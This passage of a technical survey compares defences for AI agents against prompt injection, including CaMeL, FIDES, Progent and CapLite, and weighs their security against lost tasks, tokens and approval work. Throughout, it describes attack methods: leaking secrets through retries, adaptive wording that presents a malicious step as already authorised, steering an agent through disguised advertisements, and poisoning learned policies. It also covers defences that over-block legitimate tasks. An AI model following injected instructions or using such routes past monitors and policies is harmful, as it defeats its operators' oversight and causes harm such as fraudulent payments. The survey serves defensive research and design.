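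Blocked calls can also leak data. When a policy stops a program, CaMeL can try again with a new program, but the code that restarts it does not track labels. Whether an attempt failed may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. 24 attempts could therefore reveal an amount of up to $100,000 to the nearest cent. The LLMbda theorem allows a similar leak in a single run, but Randori does not retry on real data. Companies can reduce the risk in other agents by limiting retries.

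Neither system's formal guarantees cover timing. FIDES's model leaves out how long operations take and how large network messages are, and the LLMbda theorem covers a program's results but not its speed.

### Adaptive tests

Most evidence for these designs comes from attacks that weren't written to target them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that detectors also looked strong under this kind of testing until adaptive attacks broke them. Old attacks also become less useful as tests as models improve. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a set of original benchmark cases never succeeded, even against an undefended agent. Newly generated cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which had a utility of 27.5%.

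In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written specifically for it. The adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, in the hope that the model that updates Progent's policy would permit it. The test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. Averaged over three runs, the attack success rates were:

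| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording was less likely to make the agent act. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office suite adds nothing to the comparison because the small model did not follow the injections there even without Progent.

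The study covers one small model and one attack template. It did not test attacks improved by automated search or attacks that exploit access to the model's internal calculations. It also left out attacks that use only permitted actions, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the next question. The refund cases from Zhang and colleagues partly answer that question, because Progent barely reduced the attacks' success even though nobody had tailored them to Progent.

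Defenders of these designs reply that a fixed check is harder to defeat than a classifier, which an attacker can beat just by finding wording that it misjudges. To get past a rule in ordinary code, the attacker must reach the goal through permitted actions or find a flaw in the code, its labels or its policy.

Two other adaptive tests support this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to refine, over hundreds of rounds, attacks meant to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked replies before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, looking for a known secret in a reply is simpler than deciding whether a payment is right.

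*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested agents that can produce only the actions a policy allows. An automated search for better attacks found none that succeeded against policies fixed in advance, although an attacker could still steer the agent among permitted actions. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios.

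## How much completed work, time and money does the security cost?

Test results for a single design can differ more than results for different designs. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its designers' test, compared with 84% without a defence, but it completed only 13.3% of the tampering cases that Zhang and colleagues built. Published figures can't be put into one ranking because the models, tasks and attacks differ, and sometimes the defence does too.

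The choice of attack can change which defence looks better. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a detector called PromptArmor seems to offer a better trade-off than CaMeL, with 90% utility and a 7.5% attack success rate, compared with 27.5% utility and a 2.5% attack success rate for CaMeL. But those attacks weren't adapted to PromptArmor. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack repeatedly, using only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. PIGuard, another detector, had stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero with that model, only Progent did the same against the rewritten attacks.

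Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an attack. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) do not count a supplier changing the amount on its own bill as an attack, because the supplier is entitled to set it. A benchmark without this rule could record payment of the new amount as a successful attack. The researchers ran adaptive attacks in three environments originally built to measure utility, and no defence they tested, including CaMeL, combined strong utility with strong security.

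Two teams may also test different software under the same name. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran Progent with policy updates switched off, the default in the released code. In *INFUSE* (2026), an adaptation of Progent raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%, and on three of four other measurements it reduced utility by between 64% and 75% in relative terms. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. Studies that run several defences on the same models, tasks and attacks are a better guide to the completed work, time and money lost to security.

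### CapLite

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) makes the broadest such comparison. It points out that many defences enforce something the agent's own model has written. The model writes a program in CaMeL and a policy in Progent. In IPIGuard it plans a graph of tool calls before it reads any data, and in DRIFT it writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the model writes a bad policy, ordinary code will still enforce it.

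Their own design, CapLite, leaves these decisions to fixed rules:

1. Ordinary code sorts the tools into reading and writing by the verbs in their names and descriptions, such as "get" or "pay", and blocks any tool it cannot classify. It treats every argument of a writing tool as sensitive unless the schema marks it as free text, a date, a Boolean or a choice from a list.
2. A model that sees only the user's request and the tool documentation lists all the write calls, leaving blanks for values it has to look up. No later step can add a write call.
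3. The model looks up data with reading tools, and may choose each lookup in response to the last.
4. Code extracts possible values from the results, and the model picks one for each blank. It also writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Code runs a write call only if every sensitive argument exactly matches a value in the request or one that the user has confirmed.

If a clerk types "pay invoice 4417", CapLite can call `pay_approved_invoice` with that number, and no text in the invoice can change it. If the clerk asks for this week's invoices to be paid, the invoice numbers appear only in the data, so CapLite has to ask for confirmation. An injection can still change the payment date or the text of a message, because CapLite does not treat these as sensitive.

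Xu and colleagues tested six agents on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models. Thirteen were small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. Each defence used the same model in all its roles. The attack was AgentDojo's standard message. The last column divides the tokens per run by the share of attacked tasks completed:

| Agent | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks of 13,935 | Tokens per run | Tokens per completed task |
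|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 | 156,000 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 | 169,000 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 | 81,000 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 | 344,000 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 | 59,000 |

CapLite used fewer tokens per run than the undefended agent but finished far fewer tasks, so the two used about the same number of tokens per completed task. CaMeL was expensive largely because small models write poor programs. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs still had no working program after up to ten repair attempts.

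CapLite's count of zero successful attacks follows from its rules, and two attacks designed specifically for it also failed. In one, the attacker planted a record matching the user's description, such as a file with the name the user had mentioned. The count excludes the only AgentDojo attack that just adds a sentence to the agent's answer. CapLite does not prevent that attack.

Xu and colleagues also removed CapLite's rules one at a time on eight of the models, which directly measures how much each rule reduces utility. Without the check on arguments, utility rose by 5.6 percentage points and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the model could add write calls after reading data, utility rose by 2.1 points and 53 attacks succeeded. Both gains are small compared with the 21.6-point gap between CapLite and the undefended agent on these models. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to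 plan every write in advance with a weak model and no loops or branches. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan was missing a write call or had the wrong one. Requests for confirmation caused only about 8% to 12% of these failures, even though nobody answered them in the test.

### Would stronger models pay less?

CapLite's protection should carry over to any model because code enforces it, but the utility figures are less likely to carry over. On Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL already completed more tasks under attack than CapLite (55.5% against 42.0%), because that model writes working programs and CaMeL's programs can use loops and branches. CaMeL used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on that model, compared with an average of 3.3 times across the 15 models. A better planner would also help CapLite, but CapLite would still be unable to use loops.

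Larger models did not write safer policies in this test. Progent let through 3.0% of attacks with the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.2% with the largest, though the larger models were also easier to mislead without a defence. Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's capability and how often its programs or policies failed. But their largest model is far smaller than the leading hosted models, some of which now resist the standard attack even without a defence.

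Zhang and colleagues ran several of the same defences on five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Without an attack, the agent completed 88.9% of the tasks with DRIFT and 74.9% with Progent, much closer to the undefended agent's 95.3% than in the CapLite test. DRIFT also reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 7.0%, while Progent barely changed it. Agents with stronger models seem to lose fewer completed tasks to DRIFT and Progent. But CaMeL did poorly in the same test, where the agent had to act on facts that it learned only during the run, which shows that the benefit of a stronger model depends on the task.

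### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 published defences and found that 33 need extra computing, and 18 of those call an additional language model. They also found that only seven can handle, without a person's help, a task whose next step depends on outside content, such as following a project's setup instructions. They count FIDES and Progent among the seven, but not CaMeL.

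Wang and colleagues then measured several defences on tasks of this kind, using GPT-4o mini. Task Shield, in which a second model checks whether each action serves the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent. MELON, which runs the task twice, took 1.9 times as long. Progent took 79% of the undefended agent's time because it stopped many runs early, and its utility fell below 30%.

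Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require replanning. They cover shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands, and need 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also contains a genuine instruction from a third party that the agent must follow, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. A defence therefore cannot succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds. The shares of tasks completed without an attack were:

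| Model | Undefended | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 30.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0% |

CaMeL also stopped every attack, but this means little because the agent completed no tasks. The model that writes Progent's policies had trouble choosing among more than 30 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful one. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although several of these designs rely on it in doubtful cases.

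AgentDyn contains only tasks that need replanning, so it shows the worst case for fixed plans. An accounts-payable agent would lose much less completed work, since most invoices follow the same steps. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn is also specific to the way CaMeL plans. Environment Steering, which lets the agent correct a blocked call, completed 61% of the same tasks, though with a different model.

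The tasks that strict designs prevent an agent from completing are also the ones on which an unprotected agent is most vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine the action, such as by telling the agent to follow the instructions in an email, than when the user specified the action.

### Separation of duties

Some of the cost comes from controls around the agent, whatever its planning design. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. One component proposes an action, a gate of fixed rules approves or refuses it, a third component executes it, and an auditor reviews the log. An approval works once and only for the exact file that the gate checked. Jing assumed that the attacker already controls everything the agent proposes,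 and tested 117 disguised dangerous commands and 54 legitimate ones:

| Version | Dangerous commands permitted | Legitimate commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox produced the last large gain in security and caused all the lost work. Some approved actions failed because the sandbox blocked writing to a temporary-files folder that the gate allowed the agent to use. A company could probably recover part of the 11.1% of work lost by making the two sets of permissions agree. That figure is based on six refusals, after Jing attributed five others to errors in a simulation of the sandbox. In a re-run with the real sandbox, five of 66 dangerous commands (7.6%) took effect, though not always the same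 ones as in the simulation. One of the five deleted a file on another drive.

The gate uses no tokens. Asking language models to make the same decisions cost an average of $0.22 each, and they were much worse at it. Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised commands in a smaller sample and wrongly held up 3.3% of the legitimate ones. A check by the gate took 4 to 6 milliseconds when its log was empty, but finding the oldest of 50,000 entries took 676 milliseconds, which Jing later reduced to 228.

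Jing's test covers single commands, so it does not measure how many whole tasks would fail. One refused command can end a multi-step task, or the agent may find another way to finish it.

### Agents that operate a screen

Some business software has no API, so an agent has to work from screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. CaMeL's policies can check the recipient in a call to a payment tool, but they have nothing useful to check in a click, because it has only coordinates and the same click could log in, delete a file or send money.

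Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by keeping its fixed plan and dropping its policies. The privileged model writes a program before any model has seen the screen. A quarantined model that can read images then describes the screen, finds buttons and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The answers determine which branches of the program run. Because the program has to cover so many possible situations, it averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half its steps never ran.

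Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With the small open model UI-TARS, the undefended agent completed 60 of the 339 automatically scorable tasks (17.7%). The CaMeL version completed 51 (15.0%) on its first try and 77 (22.7%) within three. The 19% improvement they report for small models compares three tries with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 109 tasks undefended. The CaMeL version completed 28.4% of those on its first try and 56.9% within five.

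Scoring an agent on the best of several tries assumes that something can recognise the successful try and that the failed ones did no harm. The second assumption is a poor one for an agent that makes payments.

The costs come from 17 OSWorld tasks, with up to five tries per task for the defended versions:

| Version | Tokens | Cost of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.8 million | $0.00 |
| CaMeL | 3.4 million | $5.40 |
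| FIDES | 53.6 million | $76.07 |
| CaMeL, checked against the page's code | 9.0 million | $11.57 |
| CaMeL, also checked against the screenshot | 11.9 million | $18.37 |

The undefended agent appears free only because UI-TARS ran on the researchers' own computers, which they did not price. The other amounts are mainly fees for GPT-5 as the planner and for the models that did the checking. CaMeL costs about $0.32 per task and FIDES about $4.47. FIDES calls the planner again at every step with the full history, whereas CaMeL calls it once per try. On a set of 60 tasks, FIDES completed almost the same share within five tries as CaMeL, 66.7% compared with 65.0%. For this test, Foerster and colleagues had loosened FIDES by letting the planner read the answers to a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the screen.

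The two checks are meant to catch branch steering by disguised advertisements. One compares the quarantined model's output with the page's underlying code, and the other compares it with a second model's reading of the screenshot. The code check alone caught six of ten attacks that used ordinary banner advertisements, and both checks together caught five of ten that used a more flexible kind of advertisement. The code check raised false alarms on four of the 17 harmless tasks, and the combined checks did so on three. A company would therefore pay two to three times as much as for CaMeL alone, lose about a fifth of its legitimate tasks to false alarms, and still miss around half of these attacks.

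## How much work do these designs ask of developers and administrators?

Someone has to build each design, describe the company's data and tools to it, and keep that description current. Benchmarks measure failed tasks and token use but not this work, and nobody has published how many developer hours any of these designs takes, either to build the first version or to maintain it for a year. The evidence is indirect and consists of what a company must change in its existing agent, how much testing a schema needed, and how often an agent has to stop and ask a person.

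| Job | Designs that require it | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the agent | Dual LLM, typed handoffs, CaMeL, FIDES | Outside text reaches the privileged model |
| Label sources and tools | CaMeL, FIDES, SPA | Outside text counts as trusted, or ordinary work stops |
| Design handoff schemas | Typed handoffs | Free text gets through, or the agent lacks facts it needs |
| Write policies | CaMeL, Progent, Data Flow Control | A harmful call passes, or ordinary work stops |
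| Decide on blocked calls | Any design that asks a person | A person approves an attack, or the task waits |
| Keep all of this current | All of them | Old rules stay in force after the systems change |

### Rebuilding the agent or adding a proxy

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, sorted seven defences by whether a business can add them to an agent it already runs. The Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL require developers to rewrite the agent so that the planning model no longer reads tool results. FIDES requires them to adopt the FIDES planner. Progent can run as a proxy, a program that sits between an unmodified agent and its tools and blocks forbidden calls. FORGE, which checks actions against logical rules, also leaves the agent unchanged.

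Narisetty and colleagues conclude that deployment onto existing agents is solved, at least in prototype. That is fair for installation, but a proxy shifts some of the work to writing policies. The proxy receives the account number in a payment call, but no record of whether the model took it from the supplier table or from an invoice. Developers therefore have to list the permitted accounts or write a check that looks them up. With CaMeL, they could use the recorded source instead. Narisetty and colleagues consider it an open question whether a proxy could track sources without access to the model's internal reasoning.

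Replacing a general payment tool with `pay_approved_invoice` is probably less work than either route, since it changes one function and not the agent's planning. FIDES has become easier to adopt now that Microsoft's Agent Framework includes it, at least for teams that already use the framework, but they still have to supply the labels and policies.

### Labelling sources and tools

Every labelling scheme relies on someone to decide where trusted data enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed, and expect deployments to fail at this step. An email's sender, its body and a summary from another agent may need different labels, and the developer has to find each boundary between them.

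Microsoft has changed the default for a missing label from trusted to untrusted in its version of FIDES. This improves security and also makes missing labels easier to find, because the agent stops doing some ordinary task and a user complains. When the default is trusted, the agent works normally and nobody notices the missing label until an attacker finds it.

An experiment by Kolluri and colleagues gives a rough idea of the work involved. They adapted their agent Prudentia to WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. They labelled whatever users had written as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. They also restricted seven of 12 browser tools, including clicking and typing, and left the other five, including scrolling and opening a tab, unrestricted. The list is short, but it depends on a security judgement that attackers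 cannot misuse the five unrestricted tools.

Products had barely begun to use trust labels by the spring of 2026. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April and found none that let users label data by trust. They attribute this more to a mismatch with how people think about data than to the effort of labeling it. Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES, released the following month, relies on developers rather than users to assign the labels.

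### Designing schemas and keeping them current

The bug-fixing agent with typed handoffs is the best-documented case of schema design. Jacob and colleagues started with 235 real bugs and set 52 aside for development, without splitting any software project's bugs between the two groups. They report "considerable testing" on the 52 before settling on a schema, but not how long it took. Even so, the agent lost about a third of its successful repairs. They want future work to automate schema design.

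The work these designs require depends heavily on the task. The shopping agent needed only two scores per review, and an invoice has fields that accountants defined long ago. A company can estimate the difficulty beforehand by asking whether an employee could do the job from a filled-in form without seeing the original document.

Schemas also go out of date. If the accounts-payable schema permits 12 expense categories and the company introduces a thirteenth, the quarantined model has to put the new kind of expense into an old category until someone updates the list. The bug-fixing agent avoids this problem for one field because its program renumbers the project's files before each run. A company could generate its list of supplier numbers the same way, but categories that need a written definition are harder to automate.

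Ahmed describes the same difficulty for agents that query business databases, and counts it among four open problems. Administrators add, rename and retire columns, and each change must be reflected in the registry that lists the existing tables and joins for the agent. If the registry is outdated, the model can write queries for columns that no longer exist, and ordinary code can reject those queries only if its own list is current. Errors are harder to notice when two columns have the same name but hold different data, such as account numbers in one table and service numbers in another. A query that joins them runs without an error but returns wrong figures.

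A new column can create a security hole too. If a developer adds a "delivery notes" column to the supplier table and lets suppliers fill it in through the portal, a tool that returns whole supplier records now returns outside text. The tool keeps its name and its "trusted" label, so nothing prompts anyone to review it. The company needs a rule that a change to a table triggers a review of the tools that read it. Ahmed calls for a procedure to detect such drift but does not test one.

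### Writing policies by hand

CaMeL needs a Python policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, expect this to become unmanageable in an organisation with hundreds of APIs, because rules would be duplicated, their logic would be inconsistent and there would be no central place to audit them. They recommend a language made for access rules, such as Rego, so that developers can write a rule like "share only within the company's domain" once and reuse it for many tools. A visual editor would let staff who don't program read and change the rules.

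They would also sort CaMeL's tool calls into three tiers:

- Green: reading public or open data needs only a basic check of where the values came from.
- Yellow: a change within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, needs a quick confirmation if any value is untrusted.
- Red: an irreversible or externally visible action, such as an email or a bank transfer, needs the full policy check and multi-factor approval.

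The tiers would reduce prompts for an assistant that mostly reads, but would remove few for the accounts-payable agent because all its payments fall into the red tier. Tallam and Miller support the idea with results from other access-control systems, not from a CaMeL deployment.

Their suggestions for cutting costs vary in quality. Storing known-safe plans for common requests, such as filing an expense report, would save calls to the privileged model, and a developer could review each plan once. In internal tests that they do not describe, stored plans and hand-written parsers together cut tokens and response time by up to half. They also suggest putting 100 receipts into one prompt for the quarantined model, which would give up the protection of processing each document separately.

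A poor policy can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes without making it any more secure. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small model writing the policies, the share of office tasks completed under attack fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. No attack on those tasks had succeeded even without Progent. The agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent.

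Many products let users write rules in plain language instead, for example in the `CLAUDE.md` file that Anthropic's coding agent reads. This takes far less effort, but Wang and colleagues point out that a misled model can ignore such rules.

### Letting a model write the policies

If a model writes the policies, the company saves labour but has a new component to protect. Its safety depends on what the model reads and on what enforces the result:

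| Method | What the policy writer reads | Can an outsider influence it? | What applies the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The user's request and trusted context | Only through data wrongly marked as trusted | Ordinary code |
| Progent, first policy | The user's request and the list of tools | Only through pasted text or tool descriptions | Ordinary code |
| Progent, updates | Also the results of tool calls | Yes | Ordinary code |
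| Self-Evolving Defense | Complete records of harmful runs | Yes | The agent's own model |
| Intent Profile | Company policies, role descriptions and the agent's configuration | Only by altering those sources | A language model |

Conseca writes a new policy for each request. It protects the policy writer by keeping outside data away from it, but the policy then cannot allow for tasks that appear only in that data, such as those on a to-do list in an email. Progent can allow for these tasks because it reads the data when updating its policy, but its protection then depends on someone refusing bad expansions of the policy. CapLite needs no policy writer because ordinary code derives its rules from the tools' schemas.

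A generated policy can be incomplete even if it is protected from attackers. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system for enforcing rules on agents, whose model-written rules covered 70.96% of what was needed. A developer reviewing such a draft has to notice what is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong line.

**Policies from past failures.** *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, September 2026) describes an agent that accumulates policies from its own mistakes. A judge model reads the full record of each run, including tool results, and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model turns the failure into a general policy that lists warning signs and responses. Before later tasks, the program selects up to three relevant policies, adds the broader rules above them, and puts them all into the system prompt.

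On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, this reduced the attack success rate from 49.0% to 0.42% and left utility without attacks at 89.7%. On customer-management tasks from a harder benchmark, indirect injections still succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% without the defense. Developers don't have to write rules, but each test began with an empty library, so the agent had to fail before it could improve. For an agent that handles payments, that first failure might be expensive. Le and colleagues suggest starting with policies drawn from earlier attacks.

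A more serious concern is that an attacker could influence the policy. Text in a malicious invoice can reach the judge, then the policy writer, and then the system prompt, which the agent trusts most. An attacker might get a harmful run judged harmless, or plant a rule that blocks a competitor's invoices. Le and colleagues note that poisoned memories have compromised other self-improving agents, but the adaptive attacks they tested were jailbreaks that did not target the policy writer. The policies are also advice to a model and are not enforced by ordinary code.

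Learned policies also need pruning. On one benchmark, 14 policies raised the refusal rate for legitimate tasks from 0% to 5.1%. When the system kept adding policies during legitimate work, the judge classified some acceptable steps as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks.

**Policies from an agent's purpose.** *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper from November, starts from documents the company already has. A model combines organisational policies, a description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration into an Intent Profile, which sets out the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and limits. If the sources conflict, organisational policy overrides the role description, which overrides the configuration. The company needs to regenerate the profile only when a source changes.

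An invoice's sender cannot influence this process. Copty and colleagues assume that the sources are authentic, an assumption worth checking if the configuration includes tool descriptions from third parties. But the model that applies the profile reads requests and tool results, so it is still a detector that an attacker can try to fool.

In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o served as the monitor and judged more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs, of which 2,480 contained a successful attack. With a profile, the monitor ranked a successful attack above another run 94.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% when it had only the raw configuration. At a fixed threshold, the monitor with a profile caught 93.3% of the attacks, but about a quarter of its alarms, roughly 730, were false. AlignmentCheck caught 91.2% with about 100 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate those alarms, and the monitor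 judges a run only after it has finished. A company's largest task may come earlier, in finding and reconciling policies and roles that are spread across many documents and systems. Copty and colleagues used short text summaries of policies and roles in their own benchmark.

### Approval as labour

A policy that blocks a doubtful call often passes the work to a person. In their February 2026 paper, Kolluri and colleagues propose counting this work. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls in run *τ* that the policy does not permit and a person must therefore approve. They define two measures:

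- The approval load is the sum of *v*(*τ*) over all tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*, that is, with at most *k* approvals each.

TCR@0 is the share completed without any help. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made labels look too costly by comparing a protected agent at TCR@0 with an unprotected one that never had to ask. Many real agents do ask. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, lets its agent read freely but requests approval for other tool calls. They therefore gave the ordinary agent the same rule and ran each agent five times on AgentDojo without attacks. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

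| Agent | Approval load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The count includes only approvals for completed tasks, so an agent can also lower it by failing more often. On WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed between one and four per task. Those tasks were easy to handle with labels because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post and didn't need to read what other users had written.

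Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse the data instead. If a user wants it to carry out ten items from an email, it can ask once whether to trust the email rather than ask for approval of ten tool calls. But that one answer covers everything in the email, including an eleventh instruction the user overlooked. Approving each call separately would have shown the user that instruction as its own request, although the user might have stopped reading the requests by then.

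Kolluri and colleagues ran these experiments without human participants. They counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed a person would approve the legitimate ones and stop attacks. They note that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attackers. A company that also wants approvals to catch the model's own mistakes, or needs them to satisfy a regulator, can remove fewer of them.

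Wang and colleagues argue that the user's role deserves as much research as the software. A request such as "fix this bug" does not specify what the agent may access or change, and only the user can supply that information. The same injection that compromises one model may also compromise a second model that checks it. They also report that, of the 21 products, 15 ask for approval during a task, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accept written policies. None relies on a model alone to infer what the user would allow. These counts show what companies are willing to ship, but they are weak evidence that approval prompts work, because such prompts are easy to build and shift responsibility to the user.

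Wang and colleagues consider the current approval process "broken". One request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. Users respond by choosing "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions, and only two of the products offer a way to narrow them again. Wang and colleagues did not study users directly, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same pattern in 290 incident reports. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Incident reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented harm, so they cannot show how often review works.

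Software could answer some permission prompts by predicting what the user would say. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) collected people's decisions for this purpose, and deliberately included data the task did not need in five of its 20 permission questions. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 85.1% for AutoPermissions, a predictor of this kind. That is about one error in every seven decisions, which may be tolerable for sharing a calendar but not for paying invoices.

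Researchers have begun to measure the approver's work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, and the study examined how the approval screen affected their choices, decision time and workload. Two of the four screens contained the same facts, but one of those two linked the facts to show the combined consequences of the agent's actions.

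*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of every action, review by a model, and four standing rules that users set in advance. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 113 people took part, all supervising the same simulated day. Setting four rules is little work for a user, but each rule covered a category of consequences, and the researchers had already assigned every action to a category. In a company, a developer or administrator would have to assign the categories for every tool, and again whenever a tool changed.

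## How do the parts combine in a working enterprise system?

Most enterprise agents need several of these designs, and the right combination depends on the agent's job. Two published rules of thumb provide a quick first check of whether an agent is dangerous.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then get the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Sometimes one set of tools supplies all three. GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server let an agent read bug reports that anyone could file, access private code, and propose public changes that exposed it. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta, and distrusts products that promise to catch "95% of attacks"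 because attackers will look for the other 5%.

The trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent that pays a forged invoice may not have leaked anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers harmful actions too. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
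- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, either a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could read email only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For instance, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

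Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's Agents Rule of Two but objected that an agent without access to sensitive systems or private data (B) can still do harm if it processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C). Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters, so an agent without B can act only in a sandbox or similar environment. Meta nevertheless changed its label for agents with two of the three properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

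For companies, the bigger difficulty is that B is nearly always present. Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing company data, tells customers to assume so because agents are useful when they work on customer records, transactions and internal documents. It also says that most agents need some degree of all three properties. The accounts-payable agent does, since it reads suppliers' invoices, has access to confidential prices and makes payments. Applying the rule correctly shows that this agent is dangerous, but is little help in designing it.

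The rule is also too coarse to tell a good design from a bad one. A tool that can send any amount to any account counts as C, and so does one that can pay only approved invoices. The count restarts with each new session, even though a saved note can carry an injection from one session to the next. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its replies.

### Three questions for choosing a design

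A developer can get further by asking three questions about the job:

| Question | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|
| Does outside content decide which action comes next? | Fix the plan or the list of actions before any model reads the content | Write the possible branches in advance. If nobody can list them, let the agent replan within a sandbox and under policies |
| Must free text reach a model that can act? | Pass on typed fields, or an opaque variable if the text only needs to be delivered | Label the text and block consequential tools once the model has read it |
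| Can the company undo a mistake? | Use narrow tools, compare values with independent records, and have a person approve large cases | Let the agent act, but log each action and keep a way to reverse it |

For the bug-fixing agent, the answer to all three questions is usually yes, so Twin Agent's short free-text hints are a reasonable risk. For the accounts-payable agent, all three answers are no, so it needs strict controls but loses little from them.

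The worst case is a task where outside text determines the action, a model with tools has to read that text, and nobody can undo the result. An example is an agent that carries out any request in a supplier's email, including requests for payment. None of the designs can make such an agent both safe and fully useful, so the company has to narrow the task or leave the last step to a person. Narrowing the task is often easier than it sounds. To handle suppliers' emails, for example, the company may need only a program with a few planned branches, one of which passes the email to a clerk.

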